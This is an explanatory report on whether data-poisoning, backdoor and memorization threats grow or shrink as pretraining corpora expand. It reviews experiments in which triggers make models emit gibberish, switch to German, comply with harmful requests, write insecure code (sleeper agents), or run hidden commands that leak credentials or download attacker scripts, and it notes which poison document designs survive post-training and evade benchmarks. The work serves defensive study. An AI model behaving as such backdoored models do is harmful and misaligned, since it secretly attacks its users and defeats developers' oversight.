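# Which training-data threats grow, shrink or stay constant as the training corpus expands

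## Corpus size and the two ways to measure a threat

Training-data threats are harms that reach a language model through the text it learns from. Some of that text is hostile, written to change how the model behaves. Some is private or under copyright, and some is wrong. Developers keep training on more text, and it isn't obvious how this affects any of these harms. A bigger corpus might dilute the bad text with good text. But it also draws on more sources that somebody could tamper with, and it usually goes into a bigger model, which needs fewer examples to learn something. The effect is hard to determine partly because researchers have measured the threat in different units.

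### Building a corpus

Developers train a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, which uses by far the most text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, code and papers. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent. Corpus size, or D, is the number of tokens a model trains on. From here on, D counts only pretraining tokens unless noted otherwise.

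Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, describes in unusual detail how it filtered its web data in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It started with 245 billion raw web pages from outside providers and from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Removing exact copies left 97 billion documents. Excluding non-English documents, which Reflection processed separately, these came to 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates reduced that to 52.7 trillion, rule-based filters to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers to 9.7 trillion, less than a tenth of the 111 trillion. Software did most of the judging. For English pages, a strong language model graded several hundred thousand documents, and Reflection trained a small classifier on the grades to score the rest.

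Adding non-English pages, code repositories and scanned PDFs brought the corpus to 13.7 trillion unique tokens. Reflection repeated much of this material, so training ran over 23.8 trillion tokens in total. The model trained on the code, for example, 2.3 times on average.

That is a normal size for 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training the larger of its two models on 33 trillion tokens, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used a smaller mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion, but they published all of it, so outsiders can search it for bad text.

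Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 each year. Its table lists GPT-2 at 11 billion datapoints in 2019 and Qwen3 at 36 trillion in April 2025. It also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion, far above the neighboring entries. All the 2026 models mentioned above used less data than Qwen3, so growth may have slowed, at least among developers who publish their numbers.

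Developers have not run out of raw text. The version of Common Crawl used in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) holds 240 trillion tokens before filtering. In the paper's small experiments, on pools of at most 10 billion tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any of five filtered versions. If that holds at full scale, developers will have a reason to train on more text, including harmful text.

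### Poisoning, backdoors and memorization

Data poisoning means placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker doesn't need access to the developer's systems. As Anthropic points out in its account of a poisoning experiment, anyone can publish a web page that might end up in a training set. The inclusion probability is the chance that it does. To trace such a page afterwards, a developer would consult its provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it.

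A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a writing style or a kind of punctuation. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the percentage of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. Drawing several samples per prompt and counting a success if any of them shows the behaviour gives a higher rate than drawing one, so the rate must be reported with the number of samples. Other poisoning attacks have no trigger and are meant to plant a false belief or make the model worse overall.

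Memorization needs no attacker. Verbatim memorization is a model's ability to reproduce a training passage word for word, which matters if the passage is a medical record or a chapter of a novel. Membership inference, a weaker kind of leak, means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. A larger corpus might reduce either one through dilution, in which an item has less effect because the model trains on more other text.

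### Count and share

The poison count is the number of poisoned documents in the training data. The poison share, or poison rate, is poisoned text as a fraction of all training text. Which measure a researcher reports matters a great deal when comparing corpora of different sizes, though not for a single corpus.

Earlier work on pretraining mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, set the share at 0.1%. At 1,680 tokens per document, 0.1% of a 12-billion-token corpus is about 7,100 documents, which one person could write with a script. For a 15-trillion-token corpus, it is about 8.9 million. If attacks needed a constant share, corpus growth alone would protect the largest models.

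In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents planted a simple backdoor in models of every size they trained. They therefore argued that the threat should be measured by the number of poisoned documents.

Share is still a sensible unit for some harms. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) deals with general damage to quality and defines it as

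Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

where ε is the poison share and P is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts clean text. Damage of this sort has no trigger to set it apart, and the corrupted text competes with all of the clean text.

Repeating documents during training complicates both measures. Ettinger and colleagues repeated their highest-rated web text up to seven times, so 250 poisoned documents that scored high enough would produce 1,750 exposures. An experiment that trains on each document only once may therefore overstate how many documents an attacker has to get into the corpus.

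### Three quantities that can move separately

"Poisoning gets easier as models scale" could be a claim about the number of poisoned examples needed for an effect, the effect of a fixed number of them, or the number of harmful items that enter the corpus. These three quantities need not change together as the corpus size D grows.

The count needed and the effect of a fixed count are easy to run together, and a fitted curve from Souly and colleagues shows how far apart they can be. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted the attack success rate, as a fraction of triggered generations, to

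success = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples in it. With 15 poisoned examples the curve gives 42% success at n = 1,000 and 26% at n = 100,000, so a hundredfold larger dataset costs the attacker more than a third of the effect. But getting back to 42% takes only three or four more poisoned examples. With 50 of them, the two datasets come out within half a percentage point of each other. So the same curve supports "more data weakens the attack" and "more data barely changes what the attacker needs". (The exact numbers deserve little weight, since Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well.)

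The number of harmful items that enter the corpus depends on the web, the crawler and the filters, and hardly at all on how models learn. Souly and colleagues expect an attacker's opportunities to grow in proportion to the dataset. But Anthropic stresses that attackers struggle mainly to get their text included at all, and that one who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could simply make that page longer.

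### A formula for the count needed

A simple way to write the dependence on corpus size is

n* = c × D^g

where n* is the poison count needed for a given effect, c is a constant that depends on the attack, and g says how fast the requirement grows. If g = 0 the count is constant. If g = 1 the attacker needs a constant share. Suppose an attack needs 250 documents at 12 billion tokens, and the corpus grows 1,250-fold to 15 trillion:

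| g | Documents needed at 15 trillion tokens | Share of tokens, at 1,680 per document |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0.0000028% |
| 0.5 | about 8,800 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 312,500 | 0.0035% (the same as at 12 billion) |

In the middle row, where g = 0.5, an attack needs more poisoned examples as the corpus grows, but the share it needs falls 35-fold, so an auditor has to find something rarer. Values of g below zero are also possible, and would mean that adding clean data reduces the number of poisoned examples needed. Real relationships need not follow a power law. In the fine-tuning curve above, the number needed grows roughly as log log n, which is slower than any positive power of n.

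The formula also gives a rough test for whether a threat grows. If the number of harmful items that enter the corpus increases as D^h, the threat grows when h is larger than g, because the supply of harmful items then increases faster than the number required. If hostile text keeps a constant share of the web and of what the filters let through, h is 1, and every threat with g below 1 gets worse. For an attacker with a fixed number of pages, h is at most 0, so any threat with a positive g shrinks as the corpus expands.

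### Bigger corpora usually come with bigger models

Measuring g is harder than the formula suggests, because developers rarely increase D alone. The main reason is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which found that, for a given amount of computing, every doubling of model size should come with a doubling of training tokens. Its experiments covered more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. This led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, and a model trained at that ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after the model in the paper. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites evidence that better data lowers the optimal ratio.

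Larger models also learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues note. So the extra clean text may make a backdoor harder to plant while the extra parameters make it easier. Adding model size N to the formula makes the problem visible:

n* = c × D^g × N^(−b)

Here b measures how much less poison a bigger model needs. If D is always 20 × N, the two factors combine into one, and n* grows as D^(g − b). If an experiment finds that n* stays flat as D and N grow in this ratio, then g and b are about equal, but both might be zero or both might be 0.5.

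The distinction matters in practice because developers no longer keep to the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. They train small models for longer because these are cheap to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 1,900 tokens per parameter for Llama 3 8B, which is 95 times the Chinchilla ratio. Suppose 250 documents are enough to attack an 8-billion-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter. If g and b are both zero, 250 are still enough at 1,900. If both are 0.5, the attacker needs about 2,400.

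Even the ratio of tokens to parameters is ambiguous for many current models, because they use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 21 tokens per parameter counting all 1.6 trillion parameters, and about 670 counting only the 49 billion active for each token. Souly and colleagues pretrained dense models, in which every parameter is always active, so it is unclear whether N should be the total or the active parameter count when extrapolating from their results.

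Other training settings also change with D. Reflection's scaling rule lowers the peak learning rate, which controls how much each step adjusts the model, as D^(−0.32), other things being equal. In fine-tuning runs on GPT-3.5-turbo, Souly and colleagues found that cutting the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed to succeed in over 80% of triggered generations from 20 to 90. A longer run might therefore resist poisoning somewhat better for reasons that have little to do with dilution. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, a 774-million-parameter model's sensitivity to random corruption drifted during training, so sensitivity depends on how far training has progressed as well as on model size.

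### What three experimental designs can show

The direct way to measure g is to vary D at a fixed model size. Souly and colleagues did this in pretraining with models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters, training each size on 0.5, 1 and 2 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. But this range is just fourfold, so even g = 0.5 would only double the count needed across it. Their fine-tuning runs cover a hundredfold range, but fine-tuning starts from an already trained model and may not behave like pretraining. The measured g also applies only to the model size tested, and training a large model with far more text per parameter than usual is expensive.

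Varying model size at a fixed D measures b. Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens. This design can show whether larger models are more susceptible, but not whether a threat depends on the count or the share of documents, because 0.1% of one corpus is the same number of documents for every model trained on it. The larger models also get less text per parameter than they would in practice.

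Varying model size and corpus size together along the Chinchilla-optimal line comes closest to a question developers face, which is whether the next, larger model built to the same recipe will take more poison to backdoor. The main runs of Souly and colleagues follow this design, from 600 million parameters on 12 billion tokens to 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens. The design yields only g − b, and only roughly. They tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents; 100 failed and 250 worked at every size. The threshold could therefore be anywhere between 100 and 250 at either end of the 22-fold range of corpus sizes, which on its own allows any g − b from about −0.3 to 0.3. At the upper limit, 250 documents at 260 billion tokens would become roughly 840 at 15 trillion, if the model grew in proportion. Evidence on when the backdoor appears during training narrows this range.

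Separating g from b properly would require a grid of training runs that vary model size and corpus size independently, and a joint function fitted to the results. The Chinchilla researchers fitted such a function for ordinary prediction error, using about 400 models. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, counting three repeats of each configuration, in what was then the largest pretraining poisoning experiment.

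## Simple backdoors need a near-constant number of documents

Most of the evidence that a backdoor needs a fixed number of documents, whatever the size of the corpus, comes from one paper. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, published it in October 2025. They pretrained 72 models on poisoned data, tried a second backdoor on an existing model, and then attacked the fine-tuning stage. Other groups have since counted poisoned examples in their own fine-tuning experiments. Over the ranges tested, the number needed hardly changes as clean data grows. But it varies a lot between planted behaviours, and the well-known figure of 250 documents applies to only one of them.

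### Pretraining 72 models from scratch

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, including the runs with half and double the usual data. Souly and colleagues put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus.

The backdoor makes a model write gibberish once the trigger appears. This is a denial-of-service attack, since the model becomes useless on any text that contains the trigger. Each poisoned document contains ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The attack is convenient to study because researchers can measure it partway through pretraining. A backdoor that switches off refusals is much harder to study because a base model will continue a harmful text anyway, so researchers have to finish pretraining and teach the model to refuse before they can measure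 the backdoor's effect.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is under a model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 50 tokens at every step has a perplexity of 50. Fluent text has low perplexity because it consists mostly of probable tokens, while gibberish has high perplexity. The researchers had each model continue the openings of 300 documents from outside the training data, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text is noticeably degraded by then.

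With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by an average of more than 200 at the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents were never enough. The 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, so the share fell about 22-fold without visibly weakening the attack. If anything, the smallest model was the hardest to poison. In Anthropic's published chart for 250 documents, the trigger raised its perplexity by about 240 at the end of training, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models.

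Because this measure is an average over prompts, a rise of 240 could come from severe gibberish on some prompts or milder gibberish on all of them. The main runs have no reported attack success rate, which would distinguish these cases.

The researchers tested the models repeatedly during training, so the training curves show the threshold more precisely than the final scores do. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, all four model sizes start to produce gibberish 20 to 25% of the way through training, after 100 to 125 poisoned documents. In the runs with 250, the starting points vary more: about 110 poisoned documents for the 2-billion-parameter model, 140 to 150 for the two largest, and nearly 190 for the smallest.

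This narrows the range of −0.3 to 0.3 that the final scores allow for g − b. If the requirement stays between 100 and 125 documents while the corpus grows 22-fold, g − b is within about 0.07 of zero. The runs with 250 documents give roughly −0.09, which means the larger models needed slightly fewer documents. The starting points are rough because they were read off a chart with three runs per line. But even with an exponent of 0.1, a requirement of 250 documents at 260 billion tokens would stay below 400 at 15 trillion, if the model grew in proportion.

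The runs with half and double the data keep model size fixed, so they bound g alone. At 600 million parameters, the density of poisoned documents ranges from one per 96 million tokens (250 documents in 24 billion tokens) to one per 12 million (500 in 6 billion). Yet the gibberish starts after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents at all three corpus sizes. Even if dilution caused all of that variation, g would be only about 0.2, and a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens would need around 1,000 documents. The 2-billion-parameter runs give a similar bound. So g and b are probably both small, and a combination like 0.5 and 0.5 looks very unlikely, at least over the range of these experiments.

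### Changing the mixture

A backdoor that produces gibberish might be a special case, since the model only has to stop writing sensible text. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, where the text has to stay coherent. They planted it in Pythia 6.9B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, which had released intermediate versions of the model together with the state of the optimizer. This let the team resume pretraining partway through instead of doing full runs. Attack success rates for this backdoor are single-sample rates.

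One set of runs resumed training for 300 steps, with poisoned samples making up 0.1% to 5% of the data. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned samples had similar attack success rates, even though those with a lower poisoned share had also trained on far more clean text. These runs were short, since 300 steps at Pythia's batch size is about 630 million tokens.

A second set of runs varied how poisoned samples were distributed across training batches. A batch is the group of texts a model processes before each update of its parameters, and for Pythia it holds 1,024 sequences. The researchers poisoned 10, 25 or 50% of the sequences in a batch, and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The attack needed more poisoned samples in total when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch, but the frequency of poisoned batches made no difference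 to the total.

Their proposed explanation is that the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. A gradient step is one update of the parameters, and all the poisoned samples in a batch contribute to the same update, so ten samples spread over ten batches would have more effect than ten in one batch. They did not test this directly. How the samples are grouped would make little difference to a realistic attack on pretraining, because a few hundred documents scattered over 100,000 or more batches would rarely land in the same one.

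Another experiment tested whether a long history of clean training makes a model harder to poison. It took versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches (roughly 73, 149 and 298 billion tokens) and trained each on ten batches consisting entirely of poison. All three reached a high attack success rate after four of these batches. They were trained at the same learning rate to keep the comparison fair, but the original learning rates gave a similar result, with more noise at the earliest checkpoint. Four full batches are about 4,100 poisoned sequences, many more than 250, so the number needed can depend on how the poison is distributed across batches even when it doesn't depend on the amount of clean data.

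Clean text that comes after the poison weakens the backdoor. When the researchers continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. In one test with five fully poisoned batches, it fell approximately with the logarithm of further training, so each doubling of the clean data lowered the rate by about the same number of percentage points. The speed of the decline varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but they found no clear rule. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

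The clean training may have made the backdoor harder for a developer to notice. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes also switched language after phrases that only resembled the trigger, which might have revealed the backdoor. This mostly stopped during the clean training. The poisoned model tested on standard benchmarks scored within one percentage point of the original on all eight.

### Fine-tuning with a hundred times more clean data

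In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. According to their fitted curve, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger.

For every poisoned example, the dataset contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest was harmless instructions, so for a given number of poisoned examples, the larger datasets only added more of these. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated clean text barely dilutes the backdoor, but it doesn't show what a hundredfold increase in refusals would do.

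The team repeated the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and added a version of the language-switching backdoor. For language switching, the attack success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Because of the cost, most results at 100,000 examples come from a single run. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it complied with harmful requests. The reason is unclear, since OpenAI doesn't publish how its service fine-tunes the model.

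In an appendix, the researchers tried to work out how constant "near-constant" is. They used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through possible formulas for a simple one that fits the data. For the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo it produced

success = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

with n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples, as in the Llama curve. Under this formula, a hundredfold larger dataset costs the attacker about five more examples at any level of success. The coefficients are not reliable, however. The formula predicts 80% success at about 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000, well below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs, probably because the published 0.9 is heavily rounded. The formula for Pythia contains no n at all. But the three checkpoints in the Pythia experiments span only a fourfold range of earlier training, in which a log log relationship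 would be invisible anyway.

The order of the training examples can affect whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant. The attack worked best when poisoned and clean examples were shuffled together, as in the results so far. When the researchers put all the poisoned examples first, the clean examples that followed mostly removed the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them the attack success rate was close to zero. When they put all the poisoned examples last, 100 or more worked well but 20 did not. In that arrangement, the number needed grew with the amount of clean data, as a model first trained on 10,000 harmless examples needed more poisoned examples than one first trained on 1,000. The researchers have no good explanation for this.

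Another reason the end of training is a bad place for poison is that developers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds. When the team did this, poison at the end had little effect. An attacker on the open web can't normally choose where a document falls in the training order, so random mixing is the more realistic case.

### Counts from other fine-tuning experiments

In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) varied the amounts of both poisoned and clean data for a subtler attack. Each poisoned example pairs a harmful request and a trigger word with a single word of agreement, so the training data contains no harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. In every setting, the attack's success rate levelled off after about 50 poisoned examples. At that point, the 1-billion-parameter model gave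 unsafe answers to around 80% of requests with the trigger, compared with less than 15% of requests without it.

The threshold changed with the content of the poisoned examples. When their requests were harmless instead of harmful, the models needed about 150 examples to learn the word of agreement reliably, and the 1-billion-parameter model then gave unsafe answers only about 20% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to agree after about 50 examples, but it stopped after agreeing and produced nothing harmful. So even if the number of examples needed to plant the agreement stays constant, the number needed to cause harmful answers may not.

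*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports a nearly constant success rate for an attack that uses poisoned examples to extract other data from a model's fine-tuning set. With 100 poisoned examples, the near-verbatim extraction rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% in one setting and between 6.0% and 6.3% in the other as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

A more demanding backdoor needed many more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) describes an agent that does what the user asks but, once the system date reaches a chosen year, also runs a hidden command that sends out the user's credentials. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model, 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They generated one output per prompt and counted the backdoor as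 installed if the model produced the hidden command on at least 90% of triggered prompts. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, and installation became common from about 1,000.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, so a bigger clean corpus gives no protection. The results strongly support a minimum count, since fewer than 750 poisoned examples never worked, even in datasets that were almost half poison. The conclusion about bigger corpora has weaker support. The clean set varied only fourfold, and at its largest, 1,000 poisoned examples still made up 24% of the data. These results don't show whether 1,000 would work among 100,000 clean examples.

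In their own figures, installation becomes more common as the share of poison rises, from none of the 18 runs with less than 15% poison to all four with more than 65%, though they also argue that grouping the runs by share shows no steady trend. The one dip, from 22 of 48 runs in one band to 6 of 17 in the next, could easily be due to chance. Count and share mostly rose together in this design, so it separates their effects poorly.

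Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in the random seed ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The training loss, which developers would normally watch, was almost identical in all four. Pallakonda and colleagues sensibly decline to estimate the probability that any particular mixture will install a backdoor.

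The counts below are only loosely comparable because these experiments used different standards of success and a pretraining document is usually much longer than a fine-tuning example.

| Planted behaviour | Models and stage | Range of training data | Poison count needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 600M to 13B, pretraining | 6 to 260 billion tokens | between 100 and 250 | Souly and colleagues |
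| Complying with harmful requests | Llama 8B, fine-tuning | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 30 to 34 for 80% success, from the fitted curve | Souly and colleagues |
| Switching to German | GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuning | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 for 80% success | Souly and colleagues |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | Llama 1B and 8B, fine-tuning | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | about 50 | Tan and colleagues |
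| Hidden command by an agent | Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | at least 750, often 1,000 or more | Pallakonda and colleagues |

In the formula n* = c × D^g, g is small in studies that have varied D widely, while c differs by a factor of 20 or more between attacks. Switching to a different behaviour may therefore change the number of poisoned documents required more than targeting a corpus a hundred times larger would. Even the small g has exceptions. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a case in which adding clean examples of the same task and format makes a fixed set of poisoned examples start to work.

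### How far the 250-document figure reaches

All the later counts in the table come from fine-tuning, so the evidence for pretraining is still mainly the original 72 models. The corpora that developers reported in 2026 are roughly 80 to 130 times the size of the largest one used to train those models. None of the 72 models trained on more than 40 tokens per parameter, and many small models released today train on far more.

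One reason extrapolation might fail is that the poisoned documents would be farther apart in a larger corpus. In the 13-billion-parameter runs with 250 documents, about a billion tokens of clean text separated one poisoned document from the next. With the same 250 documents in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the gap would be 60 billion, far longer than in any run by Souly and colleagues. Clean training eroded the backdoor in the Pythia experiments, but these covered only several billion tokens of the decline. If the decline stays logarithmic, a gap of 60 billion tokens may not hurt the attacker much. However, those experiments started from a backdoor that already worked almost every time, and a half-learned one might fade faster.

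The behaviours tested were also easy to implant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that planting gibberish in a model much smaller than today's largest does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data. That seems right. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern extends to inserting flaws into code or bypassing safety training, both of which earlier researchers found harder than producing gibberish. The SilentCall count supports this caution too, although it comes from fine-tuning. These doubts do not imply that attackers need a constant share of the corpus. If a complex backdoor needed 5,000 documents at every corpus size, their share would still shrink as the corpus grew.

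The largest gap is that Souly and colleagues did not put any of their models through realistic post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Their main runs stop at the end of pretraining. They did run a small imitation of post-training on the language-switching backdoor, training the poisoned Pythia model to follow instructions and then fine-tuning it on 2,000 German questions with English answers. The attack success rate dropped to nearly zero, with or without the instruction training. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which was backdoored through fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%.

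This test favoured the defender, because the new examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know that a backdoor switches the language has no particular reason to write such examples. The main runs copied a gibberish attack from Zhang and colleagues, who found that it mostly survived ordinary post-training, while their backdoor for bypassing refusals mostly did not. So 250 documents may be enough to plant a nuisance, such as gibberish output, that lasts into the finished product, but we can't infer much from this about backdoors that have to act through a trained agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 2,500 documents in a 100-billion-token corpus to plant such a backdoor. After post-training, it worked on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

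## Backdoors that trigger agent actions and must survive later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it still works in the finished product. After pretraining, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and preference training, where it learns to favour the better of two answers. Many then add reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a score rewards success. These stages change the parameters that a backdoor depends on, even though developers don't aim them at any particular backdoor.

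Whether a backdoor survives later training matters most for agents, which run commands and edit files as well as write text. There is much less evidence on survival than on planting backdoors that make a model output gibberish.

### Early tests of survival

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison pretraining data and then follow the models through post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. In separate runs, they planted four behaviours: writing gibberish, repeating the prompt (which may contain secrets), complying with harmful requests, and favouring a chosen product or false claim. The first three had triggers. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

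Every behaviour except compliance with harmful requests survived later training. After the trigger, up to 100% of the models' responses were gibberish. Under a hand-written extraction attack, poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did. But when harmful requests included the trigger, the poisoned models were not measurably less safe than clean ones.

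Despite this failure, the backdoor still had some effect after safety training. The poisoned models often broke down into incoherent text when given the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which were trained on only 5% of the full dataset, were not capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer.

They also tested the gibberish attack at lower poison shares. It clearly survived post-training at 0.001%, or 1 million poisoned tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or 100,000. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, which falls between these two amounts. So the gibberish attack may not need much more poison to survive post-training than to work at all. The comparison is rough because the two teams built their documents differently.

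Earlier in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported backdoors that were much harder to remove in *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to misbehave under certain conditions, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt gave a later year. According to Souly and colleagues, these backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers removed them most effectively, and it worked better on small models.

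The two results are compatible because Hubinger and colleagues started from a much stronger backdoor. Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team installed it after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that a strong backdoor can be hard to remove, but it doesn't show how much poisoned web text an attacker would need to create one.

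### A backdoor that runs commands

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor with a more dangerous behaviour could be planted and would survive later training. When the trigger appears, their poisoned agent issues a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's machine. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so one fixed command can do many kinds of damage.

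The researchers pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. At a poison share of 0.1%, that text included roughly half a million short poisoned documents. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised training on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about working in a terminal, then with preference training for safety on 9,369 pairs of answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

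They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was a family of ordinary-looking file paths that a user's own request might contain. They wrote about 1,000 new test prompts for each trigger and drew 32 samples per prompt.

The ordinary trigger worked far better. The table shows its attack success rates after all post-training, for the more effective of two document designs. Each figure averages three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

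| Model size | Tokens per parameter | Success in any of 32 samples | Success in a single sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 167 | 13.1% (0.5 to 30.6) | 0.7% (0.0 to 1.7) |
| 1.7 billion | 59 | 51.9% (24.4 to 83.5) | 10.9% (1.5 to 25.7) |
| 4 billion | 25 | 92.7% (87.9 to 96.7) | 50.9% (37.2 to 61.8) |

With the rare string, the rates over 32 samples were only 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%, and the single-sample rates were 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.8%.

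Drawing 32 samples per prompt makes even a weak backdoor look substantial. If every prompt had a 0.7% chance of success per sample, about 20% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 samples. The actual figure for the smallest model is lower because its successes cluster on certain prompts. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a trigger that many users will produce, but the single-sample rate is more informative about an attack with one chance to work. The single-sample rate also shows a steeper trend, rising about seventyfold from the smallest model to the largest, compared with about sevenfold for the 32-sample rate.

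Ordinary testing would not have exposed the backdoor. Poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on average across standard benchmarks. After post-training, they issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, and clean models never issued it.

### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The design of the documents mattered even more than the size of the model. Some documents demonstrated the behaviour in a conversation where the trigger appears and the assistant responds with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing normal practice. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 92.7% of prompts after training on statements and on 3.2% after training on demonstrations, where a prompt counted if at least one of 32 samples ran the command. With the rare string, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

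Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations later overwrite. They think statements teach something more like a belief about what a situation calls for, which nothing in ordinary post-training contradicts. They didn't test this explanation directly, but some evidence fits it. After supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor worked about as well on file paths the model had never seen (92.0%) as on those in the poisoned documents (92.2%), so the model had learned a general rule. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which isn't about attacks, also found that pretraining text about AI still affected a model's behaviour after post-training.

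The demonstrations used the wrong conversation format, which would be a simpler explanation, but the wrong format doesn't always stop a backdoor from surviving. The researchers left out the real format because they assumed that an attacker can't know which one a developer will use. Zhang and colleagues made the same assumption and also used demonstrations, yet their backdoors for producing gibberish and repeating the prompt survived. The format may matter more when the response has to be an exact command.

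The poor results from demonstrations here suggest that earlier failures may be partly due to the design of the documents. Zhang and colleagues used only demonstrations when they tried to plant compliance with harmful requests, so their negative result gives limited reassurance. The prose documents are also harder for defenders to filter out.

### What each stage of later training does

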